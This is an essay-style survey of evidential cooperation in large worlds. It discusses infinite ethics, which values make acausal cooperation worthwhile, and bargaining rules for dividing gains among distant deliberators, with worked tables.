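The cooperation condition assumes finite numbers. If n_other and n_same are both infinite, the gain and the loss are also infinite, and neither is greater.

Comparing the total value of each outcome doesn't work because, as with the infinitely many doses of medicine, the total may be the same whether or not anyone helps. If there are infinitely many units of good and infinitely many of bad, one can pair them so that they cancel out, or match each unit of bad with two units of good so that the good outweighs the bad. The total therefore depends on the order in which one adds them. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, examines this problem for utilitarians. According to *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, a theory that compares infinite totals must either make no judgements or permit everything.

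A deliberator who doubts that the world is infinite still faces the problem. Carlsmith argues in *On infinite ethics* that someone who dislikes unusual physics and unusual decision theories should still give them some credence. Any credence above zero in an infinite outcome makes the expected value infinite or undefined.

One solution, which builds on the growing regions used for the wager, is to compare densities. Let d_other and d_same be the average number of agents of each kind per unit of volume. Within a volume V around the deliberator, helping is worthwhile when

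V × d_other × r_other × b > (1 + V × d_same × r_same) × c

Dividing both sides by V turns the deliberator's own sacrifice into c/V, which shrinks to nothing as the volume grows. What remains is

d_other × r_other × b > d_same × r_same × c

If the two kinds of agent are equally common, this is the same test of ratios as in a large finite world.

However, comparing densities makes a large difference to causal decision theory (CDT). A single civilization cannot causally change the average over an infinite world, so a causalist who cares only about densities will find all her options equally good. An evidentialist's choice, by contrast, is evidence about a fixed share of an infinite population. Oesterheld notes that Bostrom calls this way of affecting an infinite amount of value through many separate decisions, each with finite effects, a "class action". He is unsure whether it makes infinite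 ethics harder or brings a solution closer.

The answer depends on how one compares infinite worlds. If one compares densities of value, class action lets the evidentialist rank her options clearly, while the causalist cannot rank hers. One could instead compare two acts place by place and add up the differences. This works well for a causalist if her acts affect finitely many places. But an evidentialist who helps expects gains in infinitely many places and losses in infinitely many others, so the sum again depends on the order in which she adds them.

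Measuring value by density also has a drawback, because it makes saving a billion lives in an infinite world worth nothing. A deliberator could use finite differences to break ties between acts with equal densities. A causalist would then have a reason to save the lives, and the evidentialist's verdict on helping would change only if the gain and loss in density were exactly equal.

The more serious difficulty is that densities depend on how the volume grows. A comment on *On infinite ethics* traces such paradoxes to taking a limit without saying how one approaches it. If civilizations are spread evenly on the largest scales, any sensible way of growing the volume should give the same density, whatever its shape or centre. Cosmologists usually assume that matter is spread this way, so deliberators who believe in an ordinary infinite space have a good chance of agreeing.

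In a less orderly world, the proportions of agents with different values might not settle as the volume considered grows. For example, a deliberator might be surrounded by shells of space, each with ten times as many agents as the one inside it, that alternate between agents who share her values and agents who don't. As the volume grows, the share of agents with other values keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. In the worked case, helping is worthwhile only if that share is above 20%, so whether she should help keeps changing with the volume and never settles.

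The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan rank one infinite world above another if it is better in every large enough region. Their method doesn't rank the options here, because neither stays better as the region grows. Bostrom has proposed using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of different sizes. These would rank the options, but which one ranked higher could depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice about which volumes count. Arntzenius sees limits in both approaches, because Vallentyne and Kagan's gives only a partial ranking, without the numbers needed to calculate expected values, and Bostrom's is intricate.

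Eternal inflation makes it hard to avoid choosing a method for counting agents. Suppose that ten times as many bubbles form in each period as in the one before, and that every bubble eventually contains equal numbers of both kinds of agent. Like-minded agents appear one period after their bubble forms, and agents with other values appear two periods after. If the deliberator in the worked case counts bubble by bubble, the two kinds are equally common, so she should help. But if she counts everyone who has appeared by a given time, like-minded agents outnumber the others by ten to one, because most bubbles are too young to contain the others. The ratio stays the same however late she stops counting, so she should decline. Deliberators could therefore agree on every physical fact about these bubbles and still disagree about whether to help, because they count differently.

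### If every possible world exists

If modal realism is true, the deliberator's choice may be pointless. Every possible world then exists, including worlds where someone exactly like her helps and worlds where someone exactly like her declines. Her choice is evidence about which world she is in, but the same worlds exist whatever she does. Oesterheld concludes that no action would then seem better than any other.

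As for the cooperation condition, she already knows that every possible pattern of helping and declining occurs somewhere, so her choice isn't evidence about which patterns exist. The same is true for someone who has simulated every distant civilization. Her sacrifice also doesn't reduce the total, because in some world her counterpart doesn't make that sacrifice.

An infinite space or a set of Everett branches might also contain every physically possible event, but that need not make choices pointless, because some events would be much more common than others. A modal realist could similarly try giving more weight to some worlds, perhaps those with simpler laws. The weights would be fixed, but the deliberator wouldn't know how much of the total weight belongs to worlds where reasoning like hers leads to helping. Her choice would be evidence about that, just as one calculator's display is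 evidence about another's. But different weights could lead to different verdicts, and deliberators who agreed that every possible world exists would have no further facts about those worlds to help them choose the weights.

Someone who is unsure about modal realism can often set it aside. If modal realism would make all her options equally good, the possibility that it is true adds the same amount to the value of each one, so only the possibility that it is false can affect her decision. But if that amount is infinite, she needs a way to compare infinite worlds before her other beliefs can make a difference.

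## Which values give a deliberator reason to cooperate

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a way of getting more of what one values, so it gives a deliberator a reason to help distant agents only if they could do something she values. Otherwise, she would have no reason to help them even if she accepted evidential reasoning, expected favourable correlations and believed in a large world.

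### What distant agents must be able to offer

Oesterheld lists five preconditions. A cooperator has to care about the state of the world, not only about her own acts or state of mind. She has to care about regions where other cooperators might live. They must be able to understand her values well enough to promote them, and have the means to do so. Finally, everyone must do better if all cooperate than if nobody does. In the cooperation condition, b is zero for someone who doesn't care about distant places or whom nobody there can help. Even if she cares and they can help, b may be too small compared with c.

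His Namuhs are a flourishing civilization with a keen interest in decision theory. They live in a distant part of the multiverse with slightly different physical laws. They care only about Namuhs, and simulated Namuhs don't count. Namuhs could not exist under our physical laws, so we have nothing to offer them. They have reason to practise ECL only if there are cooperators in places where Namuhs can live.

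Less extreme partiality need not prevent cooperation. If the Namuhs cared about all conscious beings but thought few species were conscious, we could help them by treating one another well, provided we met their criteria for consciousness.

Another of Oesterheld's civilizations cares about the whole universe but is still hard to help. Its members want mathematical knowledge to exist, and once anyone has proved a theorem, a second proof elsewhere adds nothing. They are also better at mathematics than anyone else, so they will probably discover almost everything we could.

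Distant helpers don't need a perfect understanding of someone's values. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so leaving out just our dislike of boredom could produce a future in which one pleasant experience repeats forever. Oesterheld replies that even this would be much better than a world full of suffering. In the worked case, b was 10, but helping is worthwhile whenever b is above 2.5, so distant agents need to achieve only a little over a quarter of the original figure.

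There may be no gains from trade even when everyone understands everyone else. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and a king in another universe who wants as many staples as possible. Each has 100 tons of steel, and a ton makes one unit of either product. If both rulers use half their steel to make what the other wants, the queen gets 50 units of paperclips from each universe, the same total as if she had made only paperclips. Here b equals c, so when there are equal numbers on both sides, helping is worthwhile only if r_other is greater than r_same.

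Whether the rulers can gain from trade also depends on how production works. Suppose each universe's output of a product is the square of the tons used, divided by 100. Then 50 tons make only 25 units, so splitting the steel leaves each ruler with 50 units instead of 100. But if output is ten times the square root of the tons used, 50 tons make about 71 units, and each ruler ends up with about 141. The rulers' aims are equally opposed in all three cases. Oesterheld thinks purely zero-sum cases are rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, a society's members can be both happy and virtuous.

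### How much concern for distant places is enough

Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, Oesterheld notes, but they give relatively little to charity and usually prefer local causes. Let w be the weight a deliberator gives to an event in a distant region, as a fraction of the weight she would give the same event in her own. The cooperation condition becomes

w × n_other × r_other × b > (1 + w × n_same × r_same) × c

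The 1 keeps its full weight because she makes her own sacrifice at home. In the worked case, the gain and loss are as follows:

| Weight on distant events (w) | Gain from helping | Loss from helping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 billion | about 500 million | Help |
| 1 in a million | 2,000 | 501 | Help |
| 1 in a billion | 2 | 1.5 | Help |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.2 | 1.05 | Decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Decline |

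A large world can therefore make up for very weak concern. A billion agents at a weight of one in a million count as much as a thousand agents at full weight. Weak concern and weak correlations together are harder to overcome. If w and both correlations are each one in a million, each value system needs more than about 111 billion holders, and if w is zero, no number of holders is enough.

The result is different if concern keeps shrinking with distance. The number of agents at a given distance grows roughly with the square of that distance. If w shrinks faster than the cube of the distance grows, the total concern for all agents in an infinite space is finite, and beyond some point more space adds little to that total.

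Distant agents also can't satisfy all of a person's values. A person might support legalizing cannabis but dislike her own daughter smoking it, and agents in another galaxy can't affect what her daughter does. Oesterheld calls the first a far value and the second a near value, and only far values matter for ECL. He leaves open whether the difference between the two is a bias that reflection would remove.

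Wealth might also make far values more important. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider the argument that very rich people would eventually satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest altruistically. They accept that most resources would go to whichever wants diminish most slowly, but doubt that these would be altruistic. Billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This objection matters less for ECL, because a deliberator's far values don't have to be admirable as long as distant agents can promote them.

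### Different kinds of deliberator

A total utilitarian cares equally about well-being everywhere, so her w is 1, but she has difficulty finding people to trade with. Her values are linear: twice the resources can produce twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think two linear views are unlikely to gain much from each other. If each has its own very specific best use for matter, a compromise may be little better for either side than keeping its own share. They are discussing groups that can negotiate, but the same problem would arise between distant civilizations.

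For average utilitarians, the value of what happens in one place depends on how many people live elsewhere and how well off they are, so Treutlein's assumption that value adds up across regions doesn't hold. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that average utilitarianism becomes practically additive when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough.

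In a very large population, average utilitarianism approximates critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a fixed level. If N people have average well-being A, adding someone with well-being x changes the average by (x − A)/(N + 1). When N is enormous, A and N hardly change, so each new person counts in proportion to x − A, and these amounts add up. The approximation is less reliable for an evidentialist, because her choice is evidence about what happens in a fixed share of all civilizations. It still works if the agents she correlates with affect only a small part of the universe's well-being.

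Average utilitarians can therefore have reason to practise ECL, but a larger world doesn't raise the stakes for them as it does for total utilitarians. Suppose that all civilizations have the same population and that helping changes people's well-being but not how many people exist. In the worked case, helping adds about 1.5 billion units of well-being across 2 billion civilizations, or 0.75 units per civilization. If the deliberator's civilization is the only one, helping loses 1 unit. An average utilitarian should therefore help only if she thinks the large world is at least 57% likely, whereas a total utilitarian needs a probability of only about 1 in 1.5 billion.

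People who care mainly about suffering may have more to gain from ECL, because others can sometimes prevent suffering with little sacrifice. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of digital minds. If most people cared little about these minds' welfare but could easily improve it, a minority who cared a great deal could offer something in return. For this minority, b is large, but c may be large too, depending on what others want. Filling a galaxy with happy people might also create some suffering, and a deliberator who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for this would sacrifice a great deal by helping. She could more easily offer art or knowledge that doesn't require new sentient beings.

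A strict egoist, like the player who cares only about her bank balance, has a w of zero and no reason to practise ECL. The same is true of two civilizations that each care only about themselves, even if they reason identically. But some self-interested people might want things that distant agents could provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who thinks 2,000 blissful copies of herself are twice as good as 1,000. If she doesn't mind where the copies live, she could gain from ECL.

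Deliberators who believe in strict moral duties may still care about consequences. Oesterheld notes that in Bourget and Chalmers's first survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism and 44.1% favoured ethics based on duties or virtues. Yet in the trolley problem, 68.2% would divert the trolley and only 7.6% would not. Someone who thinks murder is wrong usually also wants other people not to commit it. Distant agents could help with that, but they couldn't help someone who cares only about not committing murder herself.

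A deliberator's duties limit the help she can give more than the help she can receive. If she believes that lying is always wrong, she won't lie to promote an alien value, though she may promote it in other ways. But if her policy is to help except where her duties forbid it, similar agents will probably refuse to help where their own duties forbid it. She should therefore expect somewhat less help than if nobody had such duties.

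### Values with a limit

Someone might think value has an upper limit, so that additional good things matter less and less. The effect on ECL depends on what the limit applies to.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series that includes the essay on convergence, considers a limit on the value of the whole universe. One civilization can change so little of the universe that each unit of its contribution is worth almost the same, just as a tiny piece of a curve looks straight. An evidentialist can't rely on this approximation in the same way, because her choice is evidence about much larger changes. If she is certain of the facts, the limit doesn't affect her choice as long as she always prefers more total value to less. In the worked case, helping increases the total, so she should help. The limit matters when she is uncertain, because it can make an enormous possible gain worth less to her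 than a smaller but likelier loss.

Other people might put a limit on how much difference their own civilization can make and not care how things go elsewhere, so for them w is in effect zero. Forethought objects that such views can favour an option that gives the universe as a whole worse prospects. A deliberator persuaded by this objection would start to care about distant regions, and so might gain a reason to practise ECL.

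A limit can also apply to a particular good. Suppose someone wants a certain theorem to have a proof somewhere in the universe. A helper is useful to her only if nobody else would have proved it. With a billion agents working on their own or other people's aims, someone will probably prove it anyway, so her choice makes almost no difference to the chance that a proof exists. In this case, having a large number of agents weakens the case for ECL, though it usually strengthens it.

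People whose wants are easy to satisfy can make excellent trading partners. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that would be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way and another that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with well-being. If the first group keeps the Milky Way and the second gets the remaining galaxies, both have nearly everything they want. But the first group may not care what distant agents do. In that case, it would have no reason to cooperate through ECL, even though it could offer a lot.

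### What would be left to trade

Agents would have little to trade if reflection gave them all the same values, and trade would also fail if it left them with values that nobody else could understand or promote. ECL matters most between these extremes, but the similarity of two agents' values is a poor guide to how much they could gain from trade.

Suppose a hedonist can fill her region with bliss, which is worth 100 to her. She reasons like agents with different values, but her choices are 2.5 times as correlated with those of agents who share her values. The two groups are equally common.

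| What the other side wants | Gain from each helper (b) | Loss from each sacrifice (c) | Is helping worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of bliss | 0 | 0 | Nothing to trade |
| A different kind of bliss that can't be combined with hers | 100 | 100 | No |
| Wisdom, in a society that could also be 90% as blissful | 90 | 10 | Yes |
| The good of its own region only | 0 | 0 | Nothing to trade |

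The hedonist has more in common with people who want a different kind of bliss than with people who want wisdom, but she gains more from cooperating with those who want wisdom. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that two people who both value worship but believe in different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

The benefits of trade also depend on how many people still disagree. Suppose output follows the square-root rule from the king and queen example, and everyone's choices are perfectly correlated. Under the compromise, everyone divides their resources among the sets of values in proportion to the number of agents who hold each one.

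| Agents who hold the majority's values | Majority's gain from trade | Minority's gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 90% | 5% | 216% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 900% |

As reflection brings more people to the same values, the majority has less to gain from cooperating and the few who still disagree have more, but trade between them continues until everyone agrees.

Mistaken expectations about convergence can also discourage trade. If each side thinks that 90% of agents share its own values, the best equal compromise gives each side an expected gain of only about 0.6%. Treutlein finds that with square-root returns, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the probability that another agent is on the other side. As that probability falls, each side expects fewer partners and is willing to give each of them less. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly. Two groups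 that each expected reflection to lead everyone to its own view would therefore see little reason to cooperate, even if neither expectation came true.

Reflection might also make values uniform within each civilization but leave different civilizations with different values. Their inhabitants could still gain from ECL, though they would have had less practice at understanding other people's values. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* lists this as one of many ways cooperators' situations could differ, since there may be worlds where all intelligent beings evolved to want the same things.

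### Whether reflection would bring values together

Oesterheld considers the objection that agents wise enough to find the right decision theory would also find the right morality, leaving them nothing to trade. He replies that decision theories concern how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. He imagines twenty sadists playing the donation game, with payoffs in hours they can spend torturing someone. If their choices are correlated, each sadist gets more hours by cooperating, although it would be morally better for them all to defect. He also points out that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values.

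The example of the sadists shows that people with terrible goals can reason well about ECL. But idealized deliberators would also reflect on their goals, and the example doesn't show that sadists would remain sadists after doing so. The views of two living writers can't settle the question either, because neither writer has had centuries to think.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it, even in favourable conditions. People today agree that health and wealth are valuable, but partly because these are useful for many other ends. Someone who wants to maximize pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy preferences can both support curing diseases. But with enough technology, the pleasure maximizer might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences, and the other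 would not.

Reflection has been compared to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. If they wander at random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so walking four times as long doubles it. This is a good reason not to treat present agreement as evidence of future agreement, but a weaker reason to expect disagreement, because a random walk leaves out any argument strong enough to move people in the same direction.

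Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, humans and aliens who reflect well might come to the same moral beliefs. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the truth might seem so strange that few people would want to act on it. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may accept the truth and carry on as before. ECL depends on what agents pursue, so agents who agreed about morality but weren't moved by it could still have plenty to trade.

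A realist might answer that fully rational people would both know the truth and act on it, as Smith's view of reasons suggests. Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply is less convincing against this, because although a person can refuse to hear an unwelcome argument, some reflection procedures give the deliberator every relevant fact, even those she would rather not hear. Their argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about future people than as a claim about idealized deliberators.

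If there are no such moral facts, what is better might depend on what each person would prefer after reflecting in the way she favours. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this leaves too many "free parameters" for people to end up with exactly the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They could also have reflected in different ways.

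One reply is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which might give them a common target. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people often value experiences that are unpleasant in other contexts, as with hard exercise or sad films. They also think shared human preferences are much too vague to lead two people to choose the same experience from so many possible ones.

This is a strong argument against exact agreement but not against rough agreement. The difference matters to Moorhouse and MacAskill because they think a future that narrowly misses the best use of resources loses most of its possible value. If they are right about that too, the case for ECL is weaker, because two utilitarians who never agreed about the best experience would have almost nothing to gain from each other, like the rulers with their paperclips and staples.

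They also suspect that reflection would make deliberators more likely to hold linear values and to give distant events as much weight as near ones. More deliberators would then care about distant regions, but they would have less to gain from cooperating. ECL would be most useful if reflection made people more impartial but left many of them with values they could satisfy together, like the hedonist's and the wisdom lover's.

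### Helping as a means and helping for its own sake

A deliberator might support an alien art form because she expects similar agents to help her in turn, or because she has come to care about the aliens getting what they want. These motives can lead to different choices if she learns what every distant agent will do, so that her choice is no longer evidence about any of them. She will then stop helping if it was only a means, but may continue if she cares about the aliens' aims for their own sake.

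Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's preferences to be satisfied, especially those of people similar to themselves. The reply was that both the readers and these other people may have changed beyond recognition by then, so the readers are like a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. This is a good reply to someone who is counting on staying similar to others, but it is weaker against someone who expects to respect other people's aims however different they are.

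Deliberators who all adopt ECL as a means have converged on it, even if their values remain just as different, because they accept the same argument and act on it, as the twenty sadists do. If deliberators instead come to care about one another's aims, their values have moved closer together, and they may act as ECL recommends. This alone doesn't mean that they have converged on ECL, since a causal decision theorist who cared about others' aims could act the same way.

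Caring about others' aims also makes helping less of a sacrifice. In the worked case, suppose each act of help is worth 10 to the other side, with both sides' values on a common scale. A deliberator who cares a tenth as much about the other side's aims as about her own gains 1 from helping, which cancels her sacrifice of 1. If she cares more than that, she should help whatever the correlations are. If she cares only a twentieth as much, her sacrifice falls to 0.5, and the lowest r_other at which helping is worthwhile falls from 0.05 to about 0.025. Some concern for others' aims can therefore strengthen the case for ECL, but with enough concern she should help even without it.

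## Whether cooperators would settle on the same terms

Deliberators who accept evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and have something to offer one another still have to decide how much help to give, and to whom. They can't negotiate, so each has to work out the terms alone, and they gain most if they all arrive at the same ones.

Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who reason alike and own different amounts of cake. Each can send any fraction of their cake to the others, but they can't communicate.

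| Player | Owns | Value of a vanilla cake | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of present holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone would gain if player 1 ended up with two vanilla cakes and one strawberry, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, but infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. If player 2 sends a vanilla cake to player 1, it is unclear whether she should expect a whole strawberry cake in return or half of one. In the donation game everyone faced the same choice, so it was obvious what a matching reply would be. Here even players who think identically may not know which of the others' acts their own acts are evidence for.

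### A weighted sum with the weights left open

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators adopt the same compromise utility function and that each maximizes it in her own region. He asks only that if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should too. A version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then shows that the compromise must be a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions:

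u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

None of the weights (the λ's) has to be negative, but the theorem doesn't determine their sizes. For example, it allows a deliberator to give herself all the weight and everyone else none.

Oesterheld argues that the weights should be impartial. Suppose two cooperators in similar positions each sometimes have to choose between x units of value for themselves and slightly more than x for the other. If both favour their own values even a little, they will pass up some of these exchanges and both end up with less than they could have had. He was only moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes some value, and had no proof. Treutlein's later result that all cooperators need the same weights supports him, provided value adds up across regions and each region's options form a smooth curve.

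The amount that cooperators lose by using different weights depends on the shape of that curve. When the queen, who wants paperclips, and the king, who wants staples, had square-root returns, splitting their steel evenly between the two products gave each about 41% more than selfishness did. If each instead counts their own product double, both still gain about 34%, more than four-fifths of the possible gain. Deliberators who reached somewhat different weights would therefore lose little in this case.

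Small changes in the weights matter more with cake, because its value to each player is proportional to the amount. Suppose the weights are 1/2 for player 1, 1/4 for player 2 and 1 for player 3. A vanilla cake then counts for 1 whether it goes to player 1 or player 3, and a strawberry cake counts for 1 whether it goes to player 2 or player 3. Player 3 should get all six cakes if his weight rises to 1.01, and none if it falls to 0.99. So if reflection leads deliberators to values that are linear in resources, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, small disagreements about weights could make them act very differently.

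### Four rules for dividing the cake

Cooperators who agree to give everyone equal weight must still agree on how to scale each person's utility function. Equal weighting looks like the obvious impartial choice, and someone who didn't yet know which cooperator she would be might well choose it. A utility function has no natural scale, though, so multiplying all of player 2's values by 100 leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her 100 times the influence on the sum.

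Range normalization sets each player's worst possible outcome to 0 and her best to 1. Variance normalization rescales utilities so that each player's have the same variance across the possible outcomes, which on some assumptions gives everyone equal voting power. Bargaining theorists instead start from what each player would have without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that baseline. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had.

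Oesterheld doesn't work out these divisions, so the figures below are new calculations based on his example. The variance normalization row assumes that each cake is equally likely to go to any player.

| Rule | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets | Value to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 3, 3, 1 |
| Range normalization | 4 vanilla | 2 strawberry | nothing | 8, 8, 0 |
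| Variance normalization | 4 vanilla | 2 strawberry | nothing | 8, 8, 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.40 vanilla | 1.33 strawberry | 1.60 vanilla, 0.67 strawberry | 4.8, 5.3, 2.3 |
| Nash, from present holdings | 2.42 vanilla | 1.67 strawberry | 1.58 vanilla, 0.33 strawberry | 4.8, 6.7, 1.9 |

Each player's best outcome is to get all six cakes, which is worth 10 to player 1, 12 to player 2 and 6 to player 3. Under range normalization, a vanilla cake is worth 2/10 to player 1, 1/12 to player 2 and 1/6 to player 3, so player 1 gets all the vanilla. A strawberry cake is worth 1/10, 4/12 and 1/6, so player 2 gets all the strawberry. Player 3 has to give away his only cake.

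Let v be the amount of vanilla cake player 1 gets, s the amount of strawberry cake player 2 gets, and t the total amount of cake player 3 gets. The Nash solution maximizes (2v − 3)(4s − 3)(t − 1), where v, s and t add up to 6. This product equals 8(v − 1.5)(s − 0.75)(t − 1). The three brackets in this second form always add up to 2.75, so the product is largest when they are equal, at about 0.92 each. Every player therefore gains the equivalent of about 0.92 of a cake in a flavour they like best.

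Player 3 has no reason to accept either normalization. Oesterheld illustrates the same objection to range normalization with a millionaire and a beggar. If their values get equal weight, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's aims and gets almost nothing back. A deliberator who would gain from such a rule may be tempted to adopt it, but her choice gives her little evidence about what those who would lose by it will do. Oesterheld prefers a compromise that gives everyone the same expected gain. This still requires comparing gains between people, but a mistake in the comparison would only make the shares uneven, without leaving anyone worse off than before.

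Treutlein rejects variance normalization for a similar reason. In his two-player example, it selects an outcome in which one player loses 1 and the other gains 3. But no outcome in that example would benefit both players, so the problem could be the situation rather than the rule. The cake example is stronger evidence against variance normalization, because the rule leaves player 3 with nothing even though many divisions would benefit everyone.

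Agreeing on the weights may not be enough to settle the division either. With the weights that correspond to the Nash solution (1/2, 1/4 and 1), the Nash division has a weighted total of 6, but so does the division that leaves player 3 with nothing. Players who knew only the weights could send their cakes in incompatible ways. Treutlein shows that the problem disappears if the boundary of the set of outcomes they can jointly achieve is curved everywhere, and he thinks exact ties would be rare in practice.

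### Bargaining with unknown partners

Unlike the cake players, distant cooperators don't know one another's tastes and possessions, so Treutlein models ECL as bargaining with incomplete information. Each civilization's type, meaning its values and circumstances, is drawn at random according to probabilities that everyone knows. Each civilization learns only its own type and then estimates how common the others are. A compromise specifies what every type should do, and civilizations of each type judge it by its expected value.

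To apply the Nash solution here, deliberators must also decide how much each type counts in the product. Treutlein follows Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten, who weight each type by its prior probability. In one of his examples, three-quarters of civilizations are expected to be of one type and a quarter of the other. Without a deal, the two types can expect 0.75 and 0.25. With a deal based on these weights, they can expect about 0.92 and 0.39, gains of roughly 23% and 55%. Equal weights would give gains of about 17% and 92%. So deliberators who all accept the Nash solution can still disagree about whether to count value systems or the civilizations that hold them. One argument for using prior probabilities is that the result stays the same if someone redescribes one type as two types with identical values and options.

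Treutlein also needs a standard for when a set of expectations is reasonable. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, players choose independently, and each does best given what the others do. If value adds up across regions, the only Nash equilibrium in his model is for everyone to pursue their own values. He therefore uses dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about how everyone's acts are correlated, such that any act with a positive probability is at least as good as every alternative, given what each act would indicate about what the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium.

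He proves that any compromise at least as good for every type as universal selfishness is a dependency equilibrium. To see how the proof works, suppose each cake player believes the others will follow the Nash division if she does, and will keep their own cake if she does anything else. Then each does best by following it. The same reasoning works for the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, or any other that leaves nobody worse off, if the players hold the corresponding beliefs about it.

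This result supports the coherence of ECL but counts against convergence, because two communities could settle on different terms and, by this standard, neither would have reason to change them. Treutlein points out that dependency equilibria do little to narrow down what cooperators should believe. He also leaves open what makes two agents' decisions depend on each other, and whether the results hold if civilizations start with different prior probabilities. Deliberators who have reflected in different ways may well have different priors.

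### What happens without a deal

Bargaining solutions measure gains from a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. The table used the players' present holdings as that point. If the cake players had instead measured from owning nothing, as they might when choosing terms before learning who owned what, the Nash solution would have given player 1 two vanilla cakes, player 2 two strawberry cakes and player 3 two vanilla cakes. Player 1 would be worse off than under the division based on present holdings, and the others would be better off.

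In ECL nobody makes offers, so no negotiation can break down, and it is unclear what the disagreement point should be. The natural candidate is the outcome in which everyone acts selfishly. Nash preferred the outcome of a contest in which each side chooses the threat that most improves its bargaining position. Treutlein gives an example in which two players get 3 each if both are selfish and could get 4 each by agreement. One of them can threaten an act that would reduce the other's payoff to −3 and her own to 2. If they bargain from that threat, she gets 4.75 and he gets 2.5, less than the 3 he would get if both were selfish.

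That outcome is a dependency equilibrium too. Treutlein doubts that threats matter in ECL, since nobody issues any and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to them. His doubts are reasonable, but a careful deliberator might still feel she had to take threats into account if she thought distant agents did.

Some cooperators might also prefer a smaller deal. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players get 3 each on their own. Players 1 and 2 can help each other a lot, and can also help player 3, who has almost nothing to offer them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. If each expects the other to reason the same way, both have reason to leave player 3 out. Oesterheld warns that excluding others is evidence that others are excluding us, but this gives players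 1 and 2 a reason to be generous only if they have enough to lose from being excluded elsewhere.

Treutlein proves that when value adds up across regions, there is always some compromise that no group can gain by leaving, provided that outsiders respond with efficient deals of their own rather than with threats. But every such compromise may leave someone worse off than if everyone had acted selfishly. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives a simple case. Two players can each press a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third player. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can pay $1 to give each of them $1. Even if he does, the three gain only $3 in total, which is too little to give the first two the $2 each they can get without him and also spare him a loss.

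He would prefer that nobody cooperated, so he has little reason to join a scheme that measures his gains against a baseline where everyone is selfish. Finnveden suggests that he might still help if he expects the other two to cooperate anyway and his help is evidence that they will compensate him, so that he loses perhaps $1.50 instead of $2. Treutlein's alternative disagreement point fits this reasoning. It gives each player the payoff he could secure alone if the others made the efficient deals among themselves that were worst for him. Here, that payoff is a loss of $2.

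With this baseline, there is always a stable compromise that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, but Nash's formula does not always select it. In the example where players 1 and 2 can get 5 each without player 3, the baseline is still 3 for everyone, so the formula gives the same division as before and players 1 and 2 still have reason to break away.

### Unequal positions

Finnveden proposes an abstract procedure that agents in very different situations could all use to find the same terms. Each agent looks for a joint policy that is efficient, fair and easy to settle on, and that everyone expects to benefit from following. She then does her part of it. Because the procedure doesn't mention her own situation, her decision to use it could be good evidence that agents in very different situations will use it too.

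Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following a joint policy makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the policy tells Alice to pay and Bob to send x dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − x, so both expect to benefit from any amount between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden thinks $2.33 may be the most natural choice because each then expects to gain about 17 cents. But $2.25 maximizes the product of their expected gains, giving Alice about 12 cents and Bob 25 cents. Equal gains are also a natural choice here only because both players are paid in dollars, and a hedonist and an art lover have no such shared unit for comparing their gains.

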